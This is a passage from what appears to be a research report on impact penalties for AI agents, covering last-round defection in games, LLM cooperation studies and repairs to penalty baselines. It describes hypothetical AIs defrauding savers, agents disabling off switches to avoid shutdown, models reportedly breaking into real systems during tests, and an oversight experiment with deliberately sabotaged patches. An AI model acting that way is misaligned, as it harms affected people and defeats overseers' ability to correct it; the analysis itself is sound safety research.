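Doubt about the disaster doesn't help an impact penalty in this way. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the asteroid will miss, it incurs 1% of the penalty for a harm that would appear only afterwards. In the game, a small doubt has a large effect because a player can earn the reward for cooperation again in every round, whereas the agent's doubt enters its calculation only once.

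In 1985, Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna found another limit on the unravelling. Step 2 of the induction works because a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own. If a round has several equilibria, the players can use the difference between them as a reward.

Suppose each player can also sabotage the game. If both do, each loses 1 point, and if only one does, each loses 2. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual sabotage, because a player who stops alone loses 2 points instead of 1. In a game of two rounds, the players can agree to cooperate in round one, then defect in round two if both kept the agreement and sabotage if either broke it. Keeping the agreement gives $2 + 1 = 3$ points, while defecting in round one gives $3 - 1 = 2$. They therefore cooperate in round one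 even though both know when the game ends. Benoit and Krishna proved that in long games, under fairly mild conditions, such threats can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than he could secure alone.

The result depends on the last round still having a better and a worse outcome. This may well be true before an asteroid strike, since people who discover a fraud with a week left can still make that week unpleasant for the swindler, but it isn't true in the ruined state $z$, where only one outcome is possible.

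### Lending to a swindler when the end is known

Suppose Ann lends 100 to a Ponzi scheme in year one and expects 110 back in year two, out of what Ben lends. Ben expects his repayment in year three, out of what Carla lends. If everyone knows there will be no lenders after Carla, she knows nobody will repay her, so she refuses. Ben can predict this, so he refuses too, and Ann refuses for the same reason. So the scheme can't start if it has a known end and the lenders are rational and understand it.

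The commenter who raised the Ponzi objection to Armstrong's design partly avoided this problem by choosing customers who don't plan to withdraw their deposits until after the asteroid strikes. These customers don't need a later depositor to repay them before the end. But a saver who was certain of the strike would have no reason to save for the time after it, so the customers must expect the world to continue.

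Backward induction requires everyone to reason from the same end date. In Armstrong's design, the AI chooses as though the asteroid will hit, while its customers plan for a world where it doesn't, and this difference makes the fraud possible. The customers are right to expect that the asteroid won't hit, because the laser works.

Openness would therefore help the savers. If they knew the AI gives no weight to anything after the date of the strike, they would realise it has no reason to have their money ready by then, and they would keep their savings elsewhere. The unravelling that ruins cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would protect them, but not people facing harms that don't need their consent, such as a drained reservoir or a dam that fails in thirty years.

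### Students who know which round is last

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the effect of a known ending from the effect of a game's length. In his experiment, 390 UCLA undergraduates played prisoner's dilemmas anonymously and earned about $19 each on average. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round determined whether the game continued, with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the students knew that they would play exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths that those probabilities produce. Dal Bó never paired the same two students twice, and he arranged the pairings so that a student's choices couldn't affect how later partners behaved.

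The table compares the games that lasted four rounds on average with those that always lasted four. It leaves out each student's first three games under each set of rules, because students did most of their learning in those games.

| Round | Cooperation with a random ending | Cooperation with a known last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 34.6% | 10.6% |

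In the fourth round, the students with a random ending cooperated more than three times as often as those who knew it was the last round. The students who knew cooperated around 10% of the time, about as often as students who played only once. The known ending also reduced cooperation in round one, but cooperation stayed well above the zero that backward induction predicts.

Dal Bó also tested the threshold for the continuation factor. He used two sets of payoffs. Mutual cooperation was worth 65 points and mutual defection 35 in the lower set, compared with 75 and 45 in the higher set. Defecting against a cooperator was worth 100 in both. The formula gives a minimum continuation factor for cooperation of 0.54 with the lower payoffs and 0.45 with the higher ones, so with a continuation probability of 1/2, cooperation should be possible only with the higher payoffs. Both players cooperated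 in 18.8% of rounds with the higher payoffs and in 3.2% with the lower ones. When students played only once, the higher payoffs did not produce more cooperation. The theory correctly predicted which payoffs would lead to more cooperation in the repeated game, but cooperation was far from universal even with those payoffs.

People play closer to what the theory predicts as they gain experience. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had each subject play between 23 and 77 games with a random ending. Cooperation fell to low levels as subjects gained experience in games where the payoffs and the continuation probability ruled it out as an equilibrium.

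*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reports a reanalysis of earlier experiments and a new experiment with games of a known length, either four or eight rounds. Contrary to backward induction, the payoffs and the length of the game considerably affected how much people cooperated at first. Part of the explanation is that in a longer game, a player needs less confidence in the other's cooperation for cooperating to be worth trying, as in the calculation with tit-for-tat. With practice, people came to cooperate until some round near the end and defect from then on, and the first defection moved earlier as they played more games. Cooperation therefore unravelled gradually over many games, rather than through a player reasoning backward before the first round.

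People also seem to anticipate how their partners will play. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects to predict their partners' choices and found the predictions generally accurate. Subjects expected behaviour to develop differently when the last round was known than when it was uncertain.

A known ending reduces cooperation only a little if players can react quickly. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let people switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment during 60 seconds, while points accumulated continuously. In most of their conditions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%, although everyone knew when the minute would end. Dividing the minute into eight rounds cut cooperation to less than half of that, and it was close to zero when people chose only once. With one-second rounds, cooperation came close to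 the continuous level. Defecting early is unprofitable when the other player can respond within a second, so players are tempted to defect only in the last moments.

Shorter time steps don't change an agent's impact penalty in this way, because there is no other player to respond. If a disaster is due in a minute, the agent isn't penalised for a harm that appears after the disaster, whether it acts once a minute or once a second. The students also took many games to move towards defection, whereas a program that calculates its penalty correctly assigns zero to a late harm the first time it considers one.

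### Players whose world is about to disappear

In these experiments only the game ended. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) studies something closer to a disaster baseline. It uses the complete logs of an eleven-week test of the Korean online role-playing game *ArcheAge*, with 275 million records of 81,174 players. When the test ended in February 2012, the company deleted every character and everything players had built or earned. In the last days, no action had lasting consequences inside the game, and penalties for bad behaviour no longer mattered.

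Most players didn't turn on each other. The game allowed some fights between players but penalized killing a member of one's own race as murder. The share of killings that counted as murder started high, fell, and rose again in the last third of the test. But only 334 players committed a murder in the last two weeks. Some of them had been killing other players throughout the test, while one cluster killed far more at the end than before. Messages in the public chat stayed slightly cheerful, and players sent more mail and formed more parties.

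Players put in less work on the last day. They completed fewer quests and gained fewer levels, since the point of both was to have a stronger character later. They also made more items than usual. Kang and colleagues suggest that players no longer minded the risk of a failed attempt, because anything they lost would soon have been erased anyway. An impact penalty similarly stops deterring risk when a disaster would erase the consequences of a failure.

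Kang and colleagues also looked at players who left before the test ended. Killing other players ranked sixth among the actions these players took unusually often on their last day, compared with 48th for players who stayed to the end. Neither group could be punished later, but the game continued for the early leavers' victims. Kang and colleagues think that people who leave have lost their attachment to the game, while those who stay feel some loyalty to it.

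In one respect Alice, the AI in Armstrong's example, is more like an early leaver, because she disregards a future that other people will live through. But most players kept the peace even when nothing punished them for breaking it, presumably because they didn't want to hurt anyone or cared what their friends thought. An agent that maximises its task reward minus an impact penalty has no such motive unless its designers add one.

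The evidence has limits, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. No real person died, and some players had already been through earlier tests that ended in the same way. Players could also expect to meet the same people again when the company launched the game, so they had a future beyond the test version that the company was about to delete.

### Language models in the last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games. The results include 7,668 ten-round games about cooperation, among them several prisoner's dilemmas. The instructions stated the number of rounds, and each model received the full history before every choice.

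Three of the models show how much behaviour varied:

| Model | Early rounds | Round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% cooperation in round one | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round one, and above 54% through round nine | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

According to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro behaved most like a player with a last-period problem. The written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation until round nine, then changed to words such as "strategic" and "defect". In Affonso's main prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Against tit-for-tat, defecting only in round ten earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout.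 Gemini's pattern is therefore an excellent reply to tit-for-tat, though it differs from the backward induction solution, which is to defect in every round.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. The fall in cooperation from nearly 100% to 57% may have little to do with the game ending. The strongest models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played against fixed programs, some of which always defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after an opponent's defection, so its average would have fallen against those programs even if the game had no last round. Defecting opponents can't explain Gemini's sudden drop from above 54% to zero.

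These numbers are for particular versions of the models, and cooperation changed greatly from one generation to the next. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Each of the strongest models also played each program only once in each game.

Interpreting such tests also requires knowing whether the model knew which round was last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds and cooperated between 89 and 95% of the time through to the end. The first version of the paper compared this with what backward induction predicts. A later version withdrew the comparison because the instructions gave the number of the current round but not the total. Cooperation can be rational when the game might continue, as it might have for all the models knew.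 Similarly, good behaviour from an agent that doesn't know a disaster is coming is weak evidence of how it would behave if it did.

### When only the accounting ends

A player who defects in the last round does immediate harm. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the defector gains 1 point and a cooperating partner loses 2. The end of the game prevents retaliation but doesn't undo that loss, whereas an asteroid that strikes on time leaves nobody to suffer the late harm. Last-round defection is closer to harm that people suffer before the disaster, as when an agent locks up a woman who has ten days to live.

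If the laser destroys the asteroid, the savers in the Ponzi scheme lose their money, but there is no last period. The savers, the courts, the designers and perhaps the AI survive, so people can find out about the fraud and switch the AI off or train it differently. A human swindler who cared about his own future would take this into account. Alice doesn't, because she assigns the same value to every world in which the laser works, including those where she gets caught.

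An agent that acts on a mistaken belief that the end is near can usually learn from the mistake. Suppose an experimenter tells two players that round ten is the last, and both defect. If the experimenter then announces round eleven, each player faces a partner with a grudge, and neither will trust the next announcement. An agent that wrongly predicts an asteroid strike can also learn from its error, although too late for anyone it has already harmed. Alice may have known all along that the laser would work, so she learns nothing from a successful deflection, and even after a hundred of them she would still choose as though the next one were going to fail.

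An AI may also keep a false assumption despite evidence against it. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Their instructions had said they were in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic judged that the models tended to disregard or misread signs that the internet they had reached was real.

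Experimenters can weaken a last-period problem by making the ending uncertain, as Dal Bó did with a die. If an agent predicts a disaster, uncertainty about the date restores some of the agent's penalty, because the harm may then appear before the disaster. But uncertainty about the laser wouldn't change Alice's behaviour, since she only considers worlds where it misses.

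## Baselines that leave the disaster out

Alice ignores the savers' losses because of the baseline her penalty uses, so designers could keep the penalty and change the baseline. Researchers have suggested replacing inaction with a safe default policy, with what a person would do, or with the world's starting or current state. A commenter on one of Armstrong's asteroid posts suggested counting harm only in worlds where the asteroid misses. Designers could also take the largest penalty over several baselines, or value the world just before the disaster as though that world would continue. Nobody seems to have published these last two ideas as solutions to this problem, so the versions below are this report's own.

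### A default that is safe

Designers can replace inaction with a default policy they trust, in both the baseline and the rollouts. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a policy of following the road. The car in the baseline then rounds the next bend with clean seats, so a coffee stain incurs the full penalty. The default policy also works for an agent that takes over a moving car.

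The default doesn't have to avoid every crash. If it crashes with probability $h$ at every step, the formula for a constant risk of disaster gives the share of the penalty that remains. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a default that crashes once in 10,000 steps leaves 99% of the penalty for the stain, and one that crashes once in 100 steps leaves half, compared with the 2% left by doing nothing two steps before a bend.

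A default policy that only keeps the car in its lane would steer round every bend but run over the pedestrian at the red light, so the agent could do the same without penalty. If the default also obeys traffic lights, the agent scores 50 for stopping and 20 for driving on. But the designers have to add a rule to the default for each new hazard.

Lindner and colleagues say that experts could write a safe policy for a particular task, but that doing so takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider this an open problem that must be solved before impact penalties can be used for continuous control. In the discussion of Vika's post, TurnTrout suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens, which the penalised agent would then improve on. This saves the designers from writing rules, but the agent can copy the dumber policy's faults, such as spilling coffee on every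 trip, without penalty.

The penalty would count the Ponzi scheme only if the default policy deflected the asteroid, and designers who already had such a policy would have little need for the agent.

### Handing the decision to a person

Designers who can't specify a safe default may be able to give the agent an advisor who acts safely. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent occasionally lets this advisor choose an action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019) describes Vanessa Kosoy's work on this method. Most performance guarantees for learning agents assume either that the world restarts after each episode or that it contains no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from. Kosoy derived a guarantee that needs neither assumption, because the agent can let the advisor act.

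In 2021 Kosoy proposed judging an agent against one that always delegates to the human. By the user's own beliefs, an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user carried on alone. Kosoy's condition limits how bad the results may be and doesn't penalise distance from a baseline, but designers could use the person's behaviour as a baseline too. A competent driver would steer round the bend and stop at the light, so the penalty would count both the stain and the pedestrian's death in full. If the driver had fallen asleep, the baseline would still include the disaster.

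The approach fails when people need the AI most. If nobody else can work out the laser's coordinates, a person given the task would fail and the asteroid would hit. Suppose the saved Earth is worth 1,000 and the Ponzi scheme costs the savers 100. The world is worth 900 with the AI and 0 without it, so the comparison shows an overall improvement and doesn't reveal the fraud.

An agent may also be wrong about what the person would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically how the principle in its title can fail. Current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but experiments with a fine-tuned language model suggest that the result matters in practice. Cohen and colleagues propose the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do" instead. Read literally, it gives the agent a reason not to do something whenever it doubts that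 the person would do it.

Marklund and colleagues discuss Kosoy's proposal as a close relative of their own reference value, which removes the agent altogether. Let $r^*$ be the reward function that captures what the designer really wants, and let $H^{\emptyset}$ be the course of events if nobody deploys the agent. The baseline value is the expected discounted reward

$$V^{\emptyset} = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*_\gamma(H^{\emptyset})\big].$$

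The baseline value, which is the value of the world without the agent, can differ from the value of inaction because that world has its own transition probabilities, separate from those of any action the agent could take. In one example, the state of the world is a square on a grid. People have already moved it close to the best square, and without an agent they keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the current state and 3.7 from later improvements. Once the agent is deployed, its actions determine the moves instead of people's, so an agent that always stayed put would earn only 4.1.

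Falling short of the baseline value makes an agent's performance detrimental, but breaking a vase does that too. To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues add an orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, which is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. In the computer game Minecraft, this could be a world filled with random blocks where a city used to stand. For any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

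$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In the grid example $V^{\perp}$ is 0, so the idle agent's performance is about 0.47-catastrophic.

The definition is meaningful only if $V^{\emptyset}$ is larger than $V^{\perp}$. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases and mention only contrived exceptions, but an approaching asteroid would be a less contrived one. Suppose the world is worth 100 without an asteroid, and only 10 of that comes before the strike. An agent that deflects the asteroid and then ruins four-fifths of the remaining 90 leaves a world worth 28. This is better than the 10 the world would be worth if the asteroid hit, but measured against 100, with $V^{\perp} = 0$, it is 0.72-catastrophic. If the asteroid is due immediately, $V^{\emptyset}$ is also 0, and even doing nothing counts as fully catastrophic.

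Unlike the usual penalties, the definition uses probabilities that express the designer's uncertainty, so an agent can't lower the standard by forecasting disaster. But it also requires $r^*$, which nobody knows how to write down, so we can use it to analyse agents, but an agent couldn't compute it as a penalty.

### Only the worlds that survive

Under this repair, the agent assumes the disaster won't happen when it forecasts both the actual world and the baseline. The penalty for a late harm then rises from $\beta(1-p)D$ to $\beta D$. Suppose the asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting ($p = 0.99$), the Ponzi scheme would cost the savers 100 if it missed ($D = 100$), and the extra hardware is worth 5 to the AI. With $\beta = 1$, the AI runs the scheme under the ordinary penalty of 1, but not under the new penalty of 100, which exceeds the hardware's value. This fits the earlier point that an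 act has lasting effects only in the worlds that survive.

The same assumption removes the penalty for rescue. If the asteroid is going to miss anyway, a correct coordinate changes almost nothing, so a low-impact AI can provide it.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar design for an AI that gives stock market advice. A year later, the owners announce whether the recommended stock did better than a thousand others, and the penalty compares only worlds in which they announce that it did. In the baseline, a random choice replaces the AI's advice, so that announcement has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want this chance to be too low, because the baseline would then be a very unusual world.

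In the asteroid example, the penalty depends on how the Earth survives in the baseline. In some surviving worlds the asteroid misses, and the scheme costs the savers 100. In others, a government builds a second laser and pays for it with an emergency tax on savings, which leaves less to steal, so the scheme costs only 20. The penalty is 92 if nine-tenths of the surviving worlds are natural misses, but 28 if only one-tenth are, and in that case an AI that gains 50 from the scheme would go ahead. Designers should specify that the asteroid misses by itself, because that changes the least about the rest of the world.

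Somebody also has to decide which events count as disasters. Labeling an event a disaster is dangerous if the agent can cause it, because the penalty then ignores the worlds where it does. If the designers label fatal collisions as disasters, the penalty at the red light covers only worlds where the pedestrian gets out of the way, so the agent can drive on. If the agent labels its own shutdown a disaster, the penalty covers only worlds where nobody switches it off, so disabling the switch appears to make no difference.

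The designers should therefore write the list themselves and include only events that the agent can't cause. That rule works for asteroids but not for the winding road, where the agent can cause a crash. The stain counts only if a crash is on the list, but then the agent incurs no penalty for crashing.

The repair also doesn't penalize harm in worlds that don't survive. As in the subagent problem from *high impact from low impact continued*, a robot could behave well if the asteroid is going to miss and lock people up for their last ten days if it is going to hit. To prevent this, the designers would have to keep the ordinary penalty for harm before the strike and add the new penalty to it.

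### The largest of several penalties

Designers who don't trust any single baseline could have the AI calculate the penalty under several assumptions and incur the largest result. Each assumption applies to both the actual world and the baseline. Suppose the assumptions are "the asteroid hits unless something stops it" and "the asteroid misses by itself". The penalty for the Ponzi scheme is 0 under the first and 100 under the second, so the AI incurs 100 no matter how likely it thinks a strike is. The closest published precedent is a measure by Armstrong and Levinstein that takes the largest difference over many utility functions and sets of facts.

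The results for rescue depend on the deviation measure. The table uses a penalty weight of 1 and the earlier example in which the Earth is worth 1,000.

| What the agent does | Absolute, if the asteroid would hit | Absolute, if it would miss | Largest absolute penalty | Largest truncated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deflects the asteroid | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Deflects it, then ruins half the Earth | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
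| Deflects it, then ruins everything | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under an absolute measure, an agent that saves the Earth minimizes its penalty by then ruining exactly half of it. A truncated measure gives no penalty for saving the Earth and a larger penalty for more damage, as the designers want.

The red-light example gives a similar result if the list contains both the inaction baseline and the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent gets a penalty of 30 for setting off, because the stepwise rollout predicts a death. At the light, a truncated measure adds a penalty of 30 for driving on and none for stopping. The agent scores 20 if it stops, −10 if it drives on and 0 if it stays parked, so it sets off and stops at the light. With an absolute measure, stopping also adds a penalty of 30, so the agent never leaves A.

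But truncation again leaves the agent free to disable its off switch. Each assumption the designers add can raise the penalty but never lower it, so adding many may stop the agent from doing anything useful.

### Carrying on past the end

Designers could also tell the agent to continue both forecasts past the disaster as though it hadn't happened. Similarly, when programmers cut a training episode short for convenience, they add an estimate of the reward that would have followed.

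With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a disaster ten steps away, breaking a vase normally incurs 9.6% of the full penalty, but with the continued forecast it incurs the full penalty. The dam that gives way after fifteen steps incurs 86%, as it would in a safe world. The Ponzi scheme is also penalized, but only if the agent runs the forecast forward. Scoring just the last state before the strike would miss the harm, because the savers still think they have their money.

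Unlike looking only at surviving worlds, this works even if the agent is certain of the disaster and its model contains no surviving world. It also still penalizes harm done before the strike. But the agent has to forecast something that its own model rules out. For example, if a car is about to leave the road at speed, somebody has to decide whether the forecast has it stop on the verge or rejoin the road. And if the designers remove collisions from the forecast, the pedestrian at the red light survives in it whatever the agent does.

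The repair is too strict when the disaster is real. Suppose a family has ten steps to live and the agent could burn their furniture to keep them warm, which is worth 20 to them. Losing the furniture for ten steps would harm them by 9.6, but the agent would incur a penalty of 100 because the furniture lasts for ever in the baseline. The agent therefore lets them freeze to preserve furniture that nobody will use after those ten steps.

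### The starting state and the current state

The starting-state baseline doesn't use a forecast, so it can't include a predicted disaster. At the start, the seats are clean, the vase is whole and the pedestrian is alive, so all three kinds of damage count.

A baseline that uses the starting state fails when nobody can stop a disaster such as an asteroid strike, because the ruined Earth differs from that state just as much whether or not the agent runs a Ponzi scheme. If the agent can stop the asteroid, the baseline gives it a strong reason to do so. But it also gives the agent a reason to take a diner's sushi, because eating the sushi would move the world away from its starting state too.

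Experiments with the starting-state baseline have given conflicting results on whether agents avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues' planning agent disabled its off switch. None of Krakovna and colleagues' agents did, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. Being switched off and having a disabled switch both differ from the starting state, so the outcome may depend on which difference the impact measure rates as larger.

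Comparison with the current state, which adamShimi raised under Vika's post, also counts the stain and the pedestrian, because it counts immediate harm even if a disaster is close, as long as the measure doesn't depend on what the agent could do later. But it doesn't count the harm from the Ponzi scheme, because the savers seem no worse off just after they hand over their money than just before, and there are no savers left by the time the scheme would collapse.

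This baseline also encourages the agent to avoid shutdown, as TurnTrout objected. If the agent has one auxiliary goal worth 100, accepting shutdown incurs a penalty of $100\beta$. The same comparison would make the agent stop an asteroid, so designers can't get that behavior without risking shutdown avoidance.

### Tuning the penalty as the agent works

Overman and Bayati take another approach, in which the penalty's weight changes as people observe what the agent does. A main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. One of the options is a cautious baseline action, $a_0$. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, then score every option, and the penalty adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline:

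$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

The system picks the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full violation, and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the violation rate the designers tolerate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a violation raises the weight by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, which keeps violations to about one in twenty actions.

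Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss stays below $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks as the number of actions grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They assume that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the overseers always score other actions at least slightly differently from the baseline. A large enough weight then forces the agent back to the baseline.

The experimenters tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, and the simplest served as the baseline. Half the time, on average, the experimenters secretly told Sonnet to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

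| Rule for choosing a patch | Sabotaged patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Tuned penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Tuned penalty, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Tuned penalty, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but at the 5% target it failed to solve most of the extra issues that the unrestricted agent solved. It did better in a text adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests whether agents behave unethically to win. With a 15% target, the violation rate was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty, and the reward was about the same.

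The choice of baseline had little effect on the violation rate because the weight adjusts to make up for differences between baselines. On SWE-bench, four ways of choosing the baseline gave rates between 9.8% and 11.1%, with a 10% target. The MACHIAVELLI games have no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the option with the fewest violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond those. A similar rule would help on the winding road, where the safest available action is to steer gently.

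Late harm is harder to limit because the weight responds only to observed losses. Overman and Bayati extend the proof to losses that arrive up to $D$ steps late, which adds $D/(t+1)$ to the limit on the average loss after $t+1$ actions. If losses can arrive 1,000 steps late, this adds one percentage point after 100,000 actions. After 300 actions, it adds more than 3, so the proof guarantees nothing, because the average loss can't exceed 1.

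The guarantee doesn't cover losses that occur after the calibration period. If the system records a fraud as safe because nobody has lost money yet, the fraud lowers the weight. In the SWE-bench version, the weight can fall to zero, and the agent then ignores its overseers, including any who recognise the fraud. If the laser destroys the asteroid and a hundred frauds come to light, the weight rises steeply, but only after the savers have lost their money.

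The method can register a late harm if somebody recognises the act as harmful when the agent does it. On SWE-bench, the experimenters knew which patches they had sabotaged, so they recorded a loss immediately, even though a security flaw may do no damage until somebody exploits it. For a Ponzi scheme, an auditor would have to record the loss when the AI sells the investment. Even then, a 5% target would allow about fifteen frauds in 300 actions, and Overman and Bayati say that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

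### How the repairs compare

The table shows whether, under each repair, the penalty counts the savers' losses, it counts the coffee stain in full, the rescued vase stays whole, and the driving agent sets off and then stops at the light. It uses the simple counts from the earlier examples. The rows for surviving worlds and for continued forecasts start from the stepwise inaction baseline.

The Ponzi scheme is the hardest case, because the penalty applies to it only if the designers have described a world that survives. Taking the largest penalty can pass all four tests, but only if the measure is truncated and the list already contains the right comparisons.

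| Repair | Ponzi scheme | Spilled coffee | Vase rescue | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default policy | Only if the default stops the asteroid | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the default obeys traffic lights |
| Delegation to a person | No, if people can't stop the asteroid alone | Yes, with a competent driver | Yes | Yes, with a competent driver |
| Only surviving worlds | Yes, unless the agent is certain of a strike | Only if crashes count as disasters | Yes | No |
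| Largest of several penalties | Yes, if the list includes a natural miss | Yes, if the list includes a safe drive | Yes, with a truncated measure | Yes, with a truncated measure |
| Forecast continued past the disaster | Yes | Only if crashes count as disasters | Yes | No |
| Starting state | No, if nobody can stop the asteroid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

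## Judging harm by a fixed standard instead of a forecast

All of these baselines still require the agent to compare one course of events with another. Designers can instead judge an act by a fixed standard, by asking whether it leaves anyone below a set level of well-being or goes beyond what the user permitted. If a driving agent breaks its passenger's arm, she is worse off than an uninjured person, whether or not the car would otherwise have crashed.

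A level of well-being shows how badly off someone is, but not who caused it. Definitions of harm that use a level therefore add a test of causation, which again requires a comparison with some alternative. A permission needs no such test, because the designers only have to look at what the agent did.

### A default level and an actual cause

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm by two conditions. An act harms a person if:

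- she ends up below a default level of utility, $d$, and
- the act, rather than some alternative act, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Under the ordinary test of causation, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the act. Beckers and colleagues use a more flexible test that Halpern and Judea Pearl devised. This test also involves imagining a different act, but some other facts may be kept as they actually were.

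This matters for victims who would have died anyway. In one of their examples, a military drone can't tell two neighbouring camps apart. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees. Let $B$ be 1 if the drone drops its bomb, $S$ be 1 if the bomb kills the refugees, $K$ be 1 if the rebels kill them, and $D$ be 1 if they die. Then

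$$S = B, \qquad K = 1 - S, \qquad D = \max(S, K).$$

The test runs as follows:

1. In fact the drone bombs the camp, so $B = 1$, $S = 1$, $K = 0$ and $D = 1$.
2. If we change only $B$ to 0, then $K$ becomes 1 and the refugees still die. A plain counterfactual comparison therefore finds no harm.
3. If we change $B$ to 0 but hold $K$ at 0, because the rebels in fact killed nobody, the refugees live.
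4. The bomb therefore caused their deaths. If the default is that they are alive, the drone harmed them.

For the amount of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big),$$

where $u(o)$ is the person's utility in the actual outcome and $u(o')$ her utility in the better one. They take the largest value over all the alternatives that pass the causal test. If life counts as 1 and death as 0, the drone does each refugee a harm of 1.

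The same method solves the coffee problem on the winding road. The agent steers round the bend, so the car doesn't crash. If we hold that fact fixed, the seats would have been clean if the agent hadn't spilled the coffee. The stain therefore counts in full, even when the agent's act is compared with doing nothing.

A broken arm counts too, and Beckers and colleagues discuss a very similar case. An autonomous car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring the man inside less than a collision would have. They call this a harm but not a *strict* harm, because the alternative would have been worse. The man replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could then have avoided both the fence and the other car. If he is right, and the model includes an alert among the car's options, the harm is strict. On the winding road, the agent could have steered gently, so the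 passenger's broken arm is a strict harm.

A penalty on harm in this sense would also treat rescue differently from an impact penalty. An agent that deflects an asteroid would incur no penalty, because it leaves nobody below the default. If it could deflect the asteroid but didn't, it would be a cause of the deaths, because the test allows a failure to act to be a cause. The agent would therefore have a reason to prevent disasters, and also to step in wherever somebody was about to fall below the default.

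### A default action and a choice of paths

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the comparison with what would have happened, but let the analyst choose a default action $\bar a$ to compare with. The harm of an action $a$ is the expected value of

$$\max\big(0,\ U(\bar a) - U(a)\big),$$

where $U$ is the utility of the person affected. The expectation covers whatever remains uncertain about the default action's result once the actual outcome is known. A harm-averse agent then maximises $U - \lambda h$, where $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ a weight. This resembles a truncated impact penalty that compares the two worlds case by case, except that it measures what people care about instead of what the agent could still do.

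Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Each treatment has a death rate of 20%, but doctors prefer treatment 1. The two definitions give different shares of patients harmed:

| | Richens and colleagues, compared with no treatment | Beckers and colleagues |
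|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

Half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have died of the disease anyway. Richens and colleagues don't count these patients as harmed, while Beckers and colleagues count everyone the treatment kills. On treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and 80% of those would have lived on treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues count them as harmed too. Richens and colleagues object that people normally call such a treatment less effective for those patients, not harmful.

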